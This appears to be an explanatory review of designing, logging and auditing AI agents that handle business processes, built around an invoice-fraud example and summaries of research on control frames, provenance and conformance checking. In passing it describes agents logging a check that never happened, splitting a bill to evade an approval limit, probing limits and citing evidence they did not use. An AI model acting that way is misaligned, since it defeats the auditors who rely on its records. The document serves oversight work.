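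A procedure has a boundary gap when it describes what to do but omits the cases in which doing it went wrong. Li and Zhao give the example of a customer service rule that requires showing empathy before discussing a solution. A customer who keeps asking for the amount of a refund gets angrier with each sympathetic reply. The invoice office has the same gap if its rule is to pay whenever the account number matches the one on file.

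The runtime-value gap occurs when people know which fact matters but not what it is in the present case. For example, the office may know that the decision depends on whether the supplier really changed banks, but not know whether it did. The manager's email address in the expense example is also a missing value, but an easier one because software can look it up. Li and Zhao want procedures to replace "use judgment" with the exact question that somebody must answer before acting.

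If nobody is responsible for answering that question, there is a responsibility gap. An instruction to send complex cases to a person doesn't specify which cases are complex or what the person should decide. Li and Zhao would have the customer service agent hand over a case when it cannot reliably identify what kind of help the customer needs.

The learning gap appears after something goes wrong, when organizations often add another prohibition without asking whether they had set an existing limit in the wrong place or overlooked a relevant fact. After a fraud, for example, the invoice office might ban payments to any new account for 30 days. This would delay payments to honest suppliers without stopping a fraudster who was willing to wait.

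### Turning the phone call into a rule

To fill these gaps, Li and Zhao propose a method with five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. OPEN is a judgment that could prove wrong and the setting in which it applies. The invoice office might start with the judgment that an invoice from an existing supplier is safe to pay if its account number matches the supplier file. "Supplier payments" would not qualify, because it is only a topic.

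IS records the conditions under which the judgment holds, for instance that the company has paid the same account before and the supplier received the money.

BUT records a concrete case in which the judgment failed. Suppose the office fell for the bank details fraud two years ago, when the clerk was on leave and a colleague put the emailed details on file. BUT would record that incident. Writing the logical opposite of IS, that the company has not paid this account before, would not help because it adds no new fact.

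The analyst compares the two cases and looks for the smallest difference that explains the outcomes. Li and Zhao write the set of relevant differences as Δ(IS, BUT | Ω), where Ω is the setting, and aim for a set with exactly one member. If the set is empty, BUT has merely restated IS. If it has several members, the analyst should split the incident into separate comparisons. In the fraud, the account was new, the request came by email and the usual clerk was away. But honest suppliers also change banks and announce it by email, and the office has to pay bills while people are on leave. The decisive difference is that the real supplier had not confirmed the account, though the office assumed it had.

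This leads to a question that the agent must settle before it acts, which Li and Zhao call a suspension: has this supplier confirmed this account? If the file contains a confirmation, the agent can read it. Otherwise somebody has to ask, and the rule should name that person. The analyst should also watch how the clerk makes the call. Perhaps the clerk always takes the phone number from the original contract and has never thought to mention it. An agent that knew only that the office phones its suppliers might use the number in the fraudster's email. If the clerk is called Ana Ruiz, the finished rule could be:

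> If a supplier's bank details have changed since the last successful payment and the file contains no confirmation, hold the payment. Ask Ana Ruiz, or her deputy when she is away, to phone the supplier on a number the company held before the change. Release the payment only after the supplier confirms the account and the caller records who confirmed it and when.

ACTION means applying the rule to a live case. For invoice 1057, the agent holds the payment, Ruiz phones the supplier, who confirms the new account, and the agent pays. RESULT records what happened and what the office should change. If the supplier receives the money, the office keeps the rule. If the office later exempts invoices under $1,000 to save time, and a fraudster sends one for $900, the office can lower the limit. But if a dishonest employee of the supplier sends false bank details and then answers the phone to confirm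 them, no limit would help, and the office would have to consider a new fact, whether the person who confirms the account is independent of the person who asked for the change.

Li and Zhao propose this method but do not test it on real cases. They work through their own examples and supply a short program that demonstrates a point of logic. If a system records only whether the normal conditions hold, it has to treat a known failure and an unanswered question alike. The invoice agent, for example, could not distinguish an account known to be fraudulent from one that nobody had yet confirmed, although the first calls for a refusal and the second for a phone call. Among other hypotheses, Li and Zhao suggest that the method would reduce both missed and unnecessary handovers to people, and they outline a study that would compare ordinary rules with expanded ones on real incidents.

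There is reason to expect some benefit, because the method builds on what Li and Zhao acknowledge is a long-standing research practice of drawing out experts' knowledge by asking about unusual past incidents. They also say that their case would be weaker if the extra structure only made rules longer, or if independent analysts could not agree on the facts that matter. Disagreement seems likely, since another analyst could have looked at the same fraud, decided that the age of the account was what mattered, and written the 30-day ban.

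### The costs of writing it down

Each gap that somebody fills makes the documents longer. Nakayama and colleagues report the growth for the three workflows in their first test:

| Workflow | Original procedure | Revised procedure | Revised procedure with contextual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense approval | 21 lines | 72 lines | about 446 lines |
| Hiring | 32 lines | 110 lines | about 498 lines |
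| Copy editing | 44 lines | about 95 lines | about 380 lines |

They say that splitting the procedure into two documents saves reading, since business staff need only the shorter one. An auditor would need both, because the technical document may determine where the agent looks up the approving manager.

More text doesn't always help the agent either. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study in which files of project instructions lowered coding agents' success rates and raised the cost of running them by more than 20%, whether people or language models wrote the files. It also cites a study in which such files cut running time by 28%, and attributes the conflicting results to how well structured the files were. Garg warns that overly prescriptive instructions raise false alarms in unusual cases and hinder legitimate differences in approach. Garg thinks a team of five may not need written instructions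 of this kind, but a team of fifteen almost certainly does.

Rules also go out of date. The invoice rule will need correcting when Ana Ruiz changes jobs. A human colleague would hear about the move and ask someone else, but an agent may keep sending questions to an inbox that nobody reads. Nakayama and colleagues offer no way to detect when contextual knowledge has become stale or contradicts a revised procedure. Garg warns that teams may write their instructions with enthusiasm and abandon them within months, and suggests storing them beside the code, where people will see them in their daily work and notice mistakes. An invoice office would have to create a similar place. Until someone notices the error, an agent that follows the obsolete rule will pass conformance checking.

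The third drawback affects the people who supply the knowledge. Li and Zhao's method depends on staff describing what went wrong, but staff might stop doing so. Their paper cites research on organizational silence, which finds that employees keep problems to themselves when speaking up seems risky or futile. Orr's technicians told war stories to colleagues who did the same job, whereas a manager who decides on promotions can sometimes read a database entry listing a date, an action and a result. The colleague who put the fraudster's bank details on file might have told Ruiz about it over lunch but never agreed to have it recorded.

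A lack of failure reports is easy to mistake for success. Li and Zhao apply the general form of the estimate for an observer who sees nothing new in 60 invoices to these reports. After *T* independent cases without a new relevant fact, the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most 1 − *δ*^(1/*T*), with confidence 1 − *δ*. After 300 such cases, the limit at 95% confidence is about 1%. This assumes that the conditions of the work stay the same and that staff report every failure. If they report only one revealing case in five, the limit is about 5%, and the office can't easily tell what share they report.

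Li and Zhao ask but do not settle whether organizations should separate the story of an incident from the rule drawn from it, and keep both away from disciplinary records. The invoice rule works without the name of the colleague who was deceived, but an auditor who suspected that colleague of helping the fraudster would need the name, so deleting it would go too far. The office could keep the name in a restricted file and, before asking staff what went wrong, tell them who can open it.

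## Deciding how much freedom to leave the agent

Once the invoice office has its written procedure, it has to decide which parts ordinary software will enforce and which parts to leave to the agent. In the tightest design, code runs every step and calls a language model only for single tasks, such as reading an email. A looser design puts the procedure in the agent's instructions and relies on the agent to follow it. An agent can also choose its own steps within limits that other software enforces. In the loosest design, the agent receives only a goal, such as paying genuine bills on time.

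### Fixed code that calls a model

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes a fixed workflow as one in which developers set the steps, branches and retries in advance, and the model decides only what happens within its own step. One of its examples is Agentless, which fixes software bugs in three set stages (find the fault, repair it, check the repair) and did better than agents that chose their own steps.

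For invoice 1057, the code takes the invoice from the mailbox and uses the model to extract the supplier, order number, amount and account number in a set format. The code then finds the purchase order, compares the amounts and looks up the account in the supplier file. The code, rather than the model, holds the payment because the account is new and unconfirmed. Once Ana Ruiz has phoned the supplier, the code requests the manager's approval and pays.

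An auditor can read this code, list every path an invoice can take and run test invoices through each one. The auditor can check the model's part by comparing a sample of extracted fields with the original invoices. A plausible misreading can still go unnoticed, for example if the model picks up the number of another open order for the same amount. A gap in the procedure is worse, because without the rule about Ruiz's phone call, the code would pay every fraudster whose account had reached the supplier file.

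The main drawback is that a person must handle refused cases, such as an invoice that covers two orders or one from a supplier that changed its name after a merger.

In *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) argue for designing the process as if AI did not exist, then adding model calls only where the work requires understanding language. In their example of a law firm reviewing contracts, code identifies the type of contract and the governing law, and the model extracts clauses on matters such as termination and liability. Rules then compare the clauses with the firm's policy, with another model call where necessary. The model drafts a summary and a lawyer signs it off. With this design, the firm can predict how many model calls it will pay for, control what data it sends outside and explain to a regulator how it reached a recommendation.

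The article argues from examples and does not measure one design against another. In one example, an agent processing credit data mistakes short-term debt for income, and the error spreads into loan approvals. A model inside a fixed workflow could make the same mistake, and the later steps would also pass it on, but an auditor would know which step to examine. A process designed as if AI did not exist may also depend on clerks noticing things, as the invoice office's process did before anyone wrote down the phone call.

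### The procedure as instructions

An agent with the procedure written in its instructions can handle unusual cases, such as an invoice that covers two orders, because the model can interpret a rule that doesn't quite fit. Changing a rule means editing a sentence. The auditor can read the instructions and compare each trace with them, but nothing forces the agent to follow them, so a year of compliant runs doesn't guarantee that the next run will comply.

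The office would refuse fewer invoices but mishandle more of them. The agent might decide, for instance, that a friendly email from the supplier counts as confirmation of a new account. Its log would then show a completed check, and an auditor would have to open the email to discover that nobody had phoned.

An agent can also follow its instructions and still break a rule. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark that simulates a company's software, includes 50 tasks in which a permitted action sets off a hidden one. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, and a background process then removes that employee's clearance, a change which the agent cannot see. Fixed code could trigger the same process, but the code performs a short list of known actions, and its programmers can test what each one sets off.

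### Freedom inside enforced limits

Bulycheva and Schmedders accept more freedom for agents on narrow tasks. An airline's agent might rebook a delayed passenger or pay a refund if it stays within a tightly defined set of rules and systems. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by researchers in process management and AI, develops this idea into a general proposal called framed autonomy. A frame is a set of rules and restrictions within which agents may decide as they see fit.

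The manifesto distinguishes normative frames, which state what must or must not happen, from operational frames, which state how to do the work. For example, a normative frame might require an agent to reject student assignments that arrive after the deadline. An operational frame might add three steps: look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database, and email the student. The manifesto suggests replacing those steps with a single rule that the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then choose whether to send the email or update the database first.

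A looser rule can also easily omit something the original steps required. In this example, an agent could follow the prohibition literally and still keep the assignment, tell the student nothing and record nothing. An organization that replaces steps with prohibitions therefore has to state separately which records it needs.

Calvanese and colleagues deliberately leave open how to build a frame. It could be knowledge that the agent consults or part of another system, such as purchasing software that pays an order only after a second person has approved it. The choice matters to an auditor because an agent that merely knows about a limit can still exceed it. The manifesto also suggests dividing an overall spending limit into local ones and giving each agent access only to what its work requires. These measures limit the damage if somebody tricks one agent.

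In the invoice office, the agent could search the mailbox, read purchasing records, message staff and propose payments. The payment system would refuse any payment to an unconfirmed account, and any payment above $10,000 without a manager's approval. Only Ruiz and her deputy could mark an account as confirmed. Suppose invoice 1057 arrives without an order number. The agent finds the number in an earlier email, matches the invoice and proposes the payment. The payment system refuses because the account is unconfirmed, so the agent asks Ruiz to phone and works on other invoices until she has. It then proposes the payment again, and the system accepts it.

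The auditor can try to pay an unconfirmed account in a test copy of the system and check who has permission to confirm one. The payment system also keeps its own list of refused payments, which doesn't depend on what the agent reports. A cluster of refusals might mean that the agent keeps testing a limit or that the limit is blocking legitimate bills.

Mistakes inside the limits are harder to see. The agent might split a $12,000 bill into two payments of $6,000, and the system would accept both without a manager's approval. It might also charge a bill to the wrong order from the same supplier. Neither limits nor fixed code can enforce a check that nobody has thought of. Tighter limits would prevent some of these errors but send more ordinary invoices to staff, and Calvanese and colleagues warn that overly rigid limits take away the agent's ability to adapt. The researchers also leave open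 whether the developer, the organization that set the limits or the company that supplied the model would be liable for harm done within them.

Practitioners had asked for something similar a year earlier. For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work in process management. The interviewees worried about biased training data, staff who rely too heavily on the software, decisions that nobody can explain and decisions that the agent had no authority to make. They wanted audit logs, and they wanted an agent's freedom to depend on the risk, with more freedom to prepare data and less to change systems or write to outsiders. None had practical experience with such agents, so their answers are expectations.

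Some of those expectations conflict. One participant hoped agents would correct errors in master data, the shared records of products, prices and suppliers, on their own. Another said agents should never change source systems on their own. A supplier's bank account details are master data, so the invoice office would have to choose between these two views.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes a way to adjust such limits over time. Because people cannot approve every action during a long task, it recommends requiring approval at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. An office that did this would need to check which tasks the agent had proved reliable at, since a clean record over 500 invoices might cover only two or three with new bank details.

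### Only a goal

The best case for giving an agent a goal and little else comes from *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a 2025 essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing. It starts with a study by Ruthanne Huising of employees who mapped how their companies really worked and found duplicated effort and processes whose output nobody used. One chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through such a map. Mollick suggests that companies may be wasting their time by untangling these processes before they bring in AI.

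Mollick's reason is the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew from the history of AI. Programmers spent decades writing human chess knowledge into software, and then AlphaZero surpassed that software by playing against itself, without any such knowledge. Similarly, a company could define what a good sales report looks like and train an agent to produce one by whatever route works. In a single informal trial, Mollick compared Manus, an agent with elaborate handwritten instructions, with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on results. Both drew a chart of chess ratings, but ChatGPT agent found more credible sources, and its Excel version worked while the one from Manus had errors. Mollick concedes that it may be harder to see how an agent trained this way reached its result, and that organizations may be too messy for the lesson to apply.

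The argument does show a weakness of fixed procedures, which repeat their designers' oversights in every case. An agent whose goal is to pay only genuine bills might question a new bank account without being told to, which fixed code would never do.

But both players can see the result of a chess game, whereas a payment to a fraudster looks like a paid bill until the real supplier complains. To define good output, the office would have to say what makes a bill genuine, which requires much of the knowledge it had hoped to skip. The auditor could check results and read the trace for signs of trouble, but would have no agreed steps to compare it with. An agent could therefore pay the right supplier for a bad reason all year without anyone noticing. Few cases would come back to staff, and the cost would come from the cases the agent handled wrongly.

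*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives some indication of that drawback. Twenty experts, who could use agents as tools, did office tasks that depended on many files. They clearly outperformed agents working alone at every difficulty level, and their scores did not fall much on harder tasks. Models have improved since the test in spring 2026, so the gap may now be smaller.

### What firms build

The broadest evidence on working agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and on 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or pilot use. All questions were optional, so not all 86 responses covered every topic. Among the 60 that answered the question about steps, 68% reported that the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer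 than five. Only 31 answered the question about checking, and 74% of those reported that people checked the output.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set their agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but works freely within each task. Other teams gave agents read-only access or the same permissions as the user. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent ran in an isolated sandbox, and automated checks were run before any change went live.

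These designs suit auditors, but the teams chose them for other reasons. In a survey, 38% of practitioners named technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows. Auditors may therefore need to repeat an audit when an agent's model changes, even if the procedure has not.

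Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks, and their interviewees used models from 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

Newer studies are narrower, and most of their evidence comes from software development. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven companies used AI in production only as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. Human review remained the check that companies trusted, but it became a bottleneck as agents produced more. One participant thought comparing agents with developers was unfair because the agents did not have all the information.

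Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these judgments and often overestimated human involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often test or undo a change. A payment office would have a larger share of irreversible actions.

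Anthropic also studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because it matters more that people can step in. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data suggest that people who stop approving actions may still be watching. This would not help an invoice office whose agent pays bills overnight, when nobody is watching.

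In some organizations, it is unclear which agent actions need a person's approval. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) surveyed eleven teams in a software organization. Of the 33 people who answered one questionnaire, 32 said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands, but the teams' descriptions did not consistently specify which actions needed approval. An auditor there would first have to find out which design each team was using.

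### Turning repeated runs into fixed code

An organization can start with a loose design and tighten it later. An agent that handles the same request every day works out the same steps each time, with retries and detours. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) presents a system that turns such runs into a mostly fixed workflow.

The system groups runs that had the same purpose and removes calls that served no lasting function, such as failed attempts and lookups in technical manuals. It then treats one call as depending on another only if it uses a value that only the other could have supplied, since the order of the calls doesn't prove dependence. For example, if a payment contains an order number that only a mailbox search could have supplied, the search must come first. The system classifies each input as a constant, something the user provides, a value from an earlier step or a choice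 left to a model. It also records the evidence for every firm dependency so that an auditor could check it.

El Yadouni and Li tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One task was to request money from somebody through the payment app Venmo. Three runs had used 34 calls between them, and the compiled workflow needed 11. To see whether it worked on new cases, they withheld each run in turn and allowed the workflow only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two:

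| Withheld run | Where the recipient was | Where the other two runs had looked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venmo friends | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | Phone contacts | Venmo friends only | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | Venmo friends | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |

The total was 15 of 21. In the failed case, the workflow could not find the recipient, so it stopped without requesting money. For another task, changing a music playlist, the system produced no workflow because the runs did not show whether to add or remove the songs.

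These are cautious failures, but the evidence is thin. The 21 tests cover three runs of one task, and handwritten rules made the one choice that the system had left to a model. El Yadouni and Li do not report how often the system refuses to compile, or what compiling costs. They also warn that when an app changes, a compiled workflow may keep running and silently do the wrong thing, whereas an agent that reads the manual each time can adjust.

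Rare cases are the main worry for an auditor. If the invoice office compiled 100 randomly chosen runs into a workflow, it could easily miss the case where a supplier has new bank details, just as someone observing the clerks could. The Venmo workflow stopped because it had no recipient, but an invoice workflow would have no such signal if the fraudster's account were already in the supplier file, and would make the payment.

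Compiling could remove a check the agent used to make. The system drops a lookup if no later call, decision or answer uses the result. Suppose the agent always looks up when a supplier last changed banks, finds nothing unusual and pays. The lookup might seem to have no effect in the traces, so the system might drop it. The system has a label for steps that a policy requires, which might keep the check if the policy mentions it, but El Yadouni and Li do not test this.

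The office could add old fraud cases to the runs before compiling them. It could also keep sending every invoice with new bank details, and other unusual kinds of invoice, to the original agent and compare its decisions with the workflow's.

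## Recording agent runs and checking them against the procedure

An auditor may review invoice 1057 months after the agent paid it. By then nobody remembers the case, and the office may have changed the model, the procedure or both. Whichever design the office chose, the auditor has to work out from the records what the agent did and compare it with the procedure that applied at the time.

### What each record should hold

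A log of a clerk's work can manage with the case, the activity, the time and a name. An agent's log needs more, because an agent can start behaving differently overnight when somebody updates its model or edits its instructions. For each step, the office would want these fields:

| Field | Entry for one step of invoice 1057 | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Invoice 1057, with its order and supplier | Gather the events of one invoice, or follow a change of bank details to later payments |
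| Time | Start and end of the step | Tell whether approval came before payment |
| Agent and model version | Invoice agent, with the exact model release | Tell whether errors began with a new model |
| Procedure version | The rules in force on 10 March | Judge the step by the rules that applied |
| Tool call | "Look up supplier", with the supplier number and the reply | Tell a completed check from an attempted one |
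| Data read | Supplier file, email | Tell whether the agent opened the supplier file or only the email |
| Data changed | Account number, before and after | Reverse a wrong change, or find the payments it affected |
| Approver | The manager's name and spending limit | Tell whether the right person approved |

The procedure version matters whenever a rule changes. If the office raises the limit for payments without a manager's approval from $10,000 to $12,000 on 1 April, an unapproved payment of $11,000 is a violation in March but acceptable in May. An auditor who has only the current procedure would miss the March violation.

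A log field can be filled in and still be useless. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and applied strict tests for what counts as recording a type of information. A log records inputs and results only if it keeps their contents, such as the arguments of a tool call and the reply, and not just the operation's name, time and status. Likewise, the agent's identity counts as permission information only if the log also shows what the agent had permission to do. "Check bank details: completed" would fail the first test, since it doesn't show whether the agent compared the account number with the supplier file or with the fraudster's own email.

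Some logging tools collect these details inside the agent's software, while others intercept its calls to other systems. An agent's own log is reliable only if the agent records its actions correctly, so the office should get records of data changes and approvals from the supplier and payment systems where it can.

Developers already collect much of this detail to find bugs, but process mining software can't readily use it. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) explains that debugging platforms show individual runs but don't sort low-level actions into a standard set of activities. Without such a set, nobody can count how often payment follows approval. The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, propose a format that existing process mining tools can read. It has a few types of event: a user's request, the start and finish of an agent's task, a call to the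 model, the use of a tool, and a handover to another agent.

They tried the format in a simulated coffee shop, where four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. Eighteen practitioners produced 371 traces, including some with deliberately induced failures, and explored them on dashboards. The practitioners considered this kind of transparency necessary for trusting agents. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the dashboards helped them catch more faults. The requirements behind the format cover things such as cost, time and errors, but not the procedure version or the approver, so the invoice office would have to add both.

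If each event has only one case number, the analyst must choose whether to follow invoices or suppliers. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) notes that traditional logs flatten networks of orders, invoices and other records into separate cases, whereas object-centric logs can link one event to many objects. In an object-centric log, the change of account would appear in the supplier's history and in the history of each invoice it affected.

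Standard formats can make different behavior look the same. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) built a planning agent in two software frameworks and gave each version three tasks. The measured variety of actions and tools was identical because the study had converted all the runs to the same five-step trace. Arigbabu warns that this does not show that the two versions behaved identically. The cost of one version also appeared as zero, although the runs had not returned enough pricing data to estimate it. An invoice log therefore needs different entries for "the agent changed nothing" and "nobody recorded what the agent changed".

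*AgentTrace* (2026), which proposes another logging format, requires a record to fit the format, preserve the order of events, be faithful to the agent's behavior and work with other analysis tools. Software can easily test whether a record fits the format, but testing whether it is faithful requires a second source, such as the bank's own list of payments.

Detailed records take up a lot of space. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) suggests keeping a statistical sample, recording more when something unusual happens, and retaining records selectively. A sample is good enough for tracking speed and cost, but it can miss rare cases. If five invoices in a year had new bank details and the office kept a random tenth of its runs, there would be a 59% chance that it kept none of the five. The office should keep all runs of that kind in full, in addition to any records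 the law requires.

### From a list of events to a record of evidence

The agent that accepted a friendly email as confirmation of a new account logged four steps: it opened the supplier file, read the email, recorded the account as confirmed, and then made the payment. This order suggests that the agent relied on the email, but does not prove it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, distinguish two ways of recording such connections. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run that links each step to the data it used and produced, and to whatever triggered or shaped it. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same graph, limited to the links that show which evidence supports, contradicts or invalidates a conclusion, and which content came from which source. The distinction is useful because information can influence a decision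 without justifying it. The email may have caused the agent to accept the account, but an email from an unverified sender is no evidence that the account belongs to the supplier. The survey deliberately excludes links based only on the order of steps.

Some links are more reliable than others. The software that runs the agent can record directly that the agent opened a file. A person or another model has to judge afterwards whether the file supports the conclusion, and finding out whether the agent would have decided differently without the file usually means replaying the run with it removed. The least reliable links are those the agent declares itself, for example by citing the email as proof, because it may cite a passage it never used.

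This also applies to the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Vu's practitioners wanted to examine it, and their log format has a field for it. But the survey points out that this reasoning is text the model wrote and does not directly show how the model reached its output. An auditor can treat it as a lead to check against other records, as they would a clerk's explanation.

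Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the logging and provenance systems they compared protect records against later changes. They found no mention of signatures or any other means of revealing tampering in the systems' descriptions. Without such protection, an auditor has to trust that whoever holds the trace, usually the organization being audited, has not altered it.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) addresses the problem that a reviewer can see every event of a session and still not know which ones matter for a given conclusion. It describes a system that runs beside an agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results unchanged. A second agent then groups these records into pieces of evidence and phases of work, and adds labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts from the final claim and follows the links back. For invoice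 1057, the reviewer would click on "account confirmed" and find an email instead of the required phone call.

In one of the two case studies, a coding agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests. The agent checked how the library treats missing points on a route only after that, then added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final status included one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the function.

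Only the copied records in this system are fixed. The groups and links are the second agent's interpretation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A mistaken "supports" link from the email to the confirmed account would make a worthless check look sound, so the auditor still has to open the email. The two case studies show how a review might go but do not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than without it.

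### Comparing a run with the procedure

Conformance checking needs a log and a model of the procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies still do not use conformance checking widely, partly because many have no process model and partly because it can require heavy computation. An office that has standardized its work for an agent at least has the process model.

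The leading technique is alignment, which places a trace beside the permitted sequence of steps that fits it best. Here is the alignment for a run in which the agent paid without the manager's approval:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Receive | Match | Check | – | Pay |
| Procedure | Receive | Match | Check | Approve | Pay |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) defines three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the trace and the procedure advance together. A model move is a step in the procedure that is missing from the trace. A log move is a step in the trace that the procedure does not allow at that point. Synchronous moves carry no penalty, while model moves and log moves normally carry a penalty of 1 each. The software searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, which is 1 for this run.

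One missing step matters more in a process of five steps than in one of fifty, so analysts convert the cost to a fitness score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst alignment)

The worst alignment matches no event in the trace to a step in the procedure. It consists of a log move for every event and a model move for every step on the shortest path through the procedure, as *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) explains. The agent's trace has four events and the procedure has five steps, so the worst cost is 9 and the fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

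Such a run is hard to notice in an average. If 20 of 1,000 runs skip approval and score 0.89, and the rest comply and score 1, the mean fitness is (980 × 1 + 20 × 0.89) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.998. A manager who saw only that figure would probably be satisfied, although 20 payments had gone out without approval.

The score also depends on how many steps are misplaced, not on how much harm they could do. *Business Process Variant Analysis* (2019) gives the example of an approval at the wrong point in an order process. The alignment needs two moves to account for it, a log move where the approval occurred and a model move where it should have been. If the invoice agent pays before the manager approves, the best alignment therefore costs 2 and the worst costs 10. The resulting fitness is 0.80, which is lower than if the approval had been skipped entirely.

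An analyst can change the costs, for example by using one of the schemes Schwanen and van der Aalst mention, which treat certain steps as milestones and assign a very large cost to omitting them. If a missing approval costs 10 instead of 1, the unapproved run has a best cost of 10 and a worst cost of 18, so its fitness drops to 0.44. The mean fitness for all 1,000 runs is still about 0.989, so the auditor would do better to list every run that lacks an approval and open each one.

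Weights do not help detect the fraud described earlier, in which the false account number was already in the supplier file. That run contains all five steps in order, so every move is synchronous and the fitness is 1.0.

Adding Ana Ruiz's phone call to the procedure helps only if the model also contains the condition for making it. Without that condition, a run that omitted the call would still conform to a model with two branches, one with the call and one without, because the alignment would match it to the branch for ordinary invoices. To find the omission, the software needs data showing that the bank details had changed. Rehse and colleagues note that researchers have extended conformance checking from the order of steps to the data and the people involved, as this case requires.

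The calculation time depends heavily on the shape of the process. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that finding the best alignment is hard in general, even for some simple types of model, and that steps running in parallel are a major reason. They also show that computing time grows manageably with size for one class of models in which only one step is active at a time. An office that puts its steps in a single sequence with simple choices therefore makes them faster to check as well as easier to read.

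Many agents have no formal model, only instructions in prose. *ContractEval* (2026) adapts the method to these agents. For each request, it builds a graph of the obligations that apply and looks for evidence that the agent met them. The graph for invoice 1057 would include the phone call, which an ordinary invoice doesn't require. Somebody should check a sample of the graphs against the procedure for missing obligations.

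### Rules about order

An office can also check its most important requirements one at a time. Like the normative frames described earlier, a rule such as "no payment before approval" leaves the order of the other steps open, so an office checking that rule does not count harmless reordering as a deviation.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for such rules. It builds on temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. One of the paper's examples, G(search → F cite), requires that after every search, the agent eventually cites something. Rules can also refer to data, so the office could require the approval to be for the same invoice and amount as the payment.

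Software can enforce some of these rules during a run. For example, it can block a payment call if no approval has come. But if a rule says somebody must eventually resolve every held payment, the software has to wait until the run ends to check it, because a resolution might still come before then.

The compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the approval rule has a weight of 5 and five other rules have a weight of 1 each, a run that breaks only the approval rule scores 0.5. Whoever writes the rules also chooses the weights, and different weights could give the same run a much higher or lower score.

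The two researchers tested seven models on 12 types of procedure at five levels of difficulty. The tasks required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and the tools did simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so that a model could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, it worked unaided. In the second, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. In the third, the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The last column of the table shows how often the unaided models passed the checks on the overall order of steps.

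| Model | Score unaided | Score with warnings | Score with forced ending | Order checks passed, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 45% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 11% |
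| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 12% |

Every model did worst at following the required order of steps, and most were far better at choosing the right branch and supplying the right arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the final answers right but passed only 15% of the order checks, so a test of its answers alone would have missed nearly all of its order violations.

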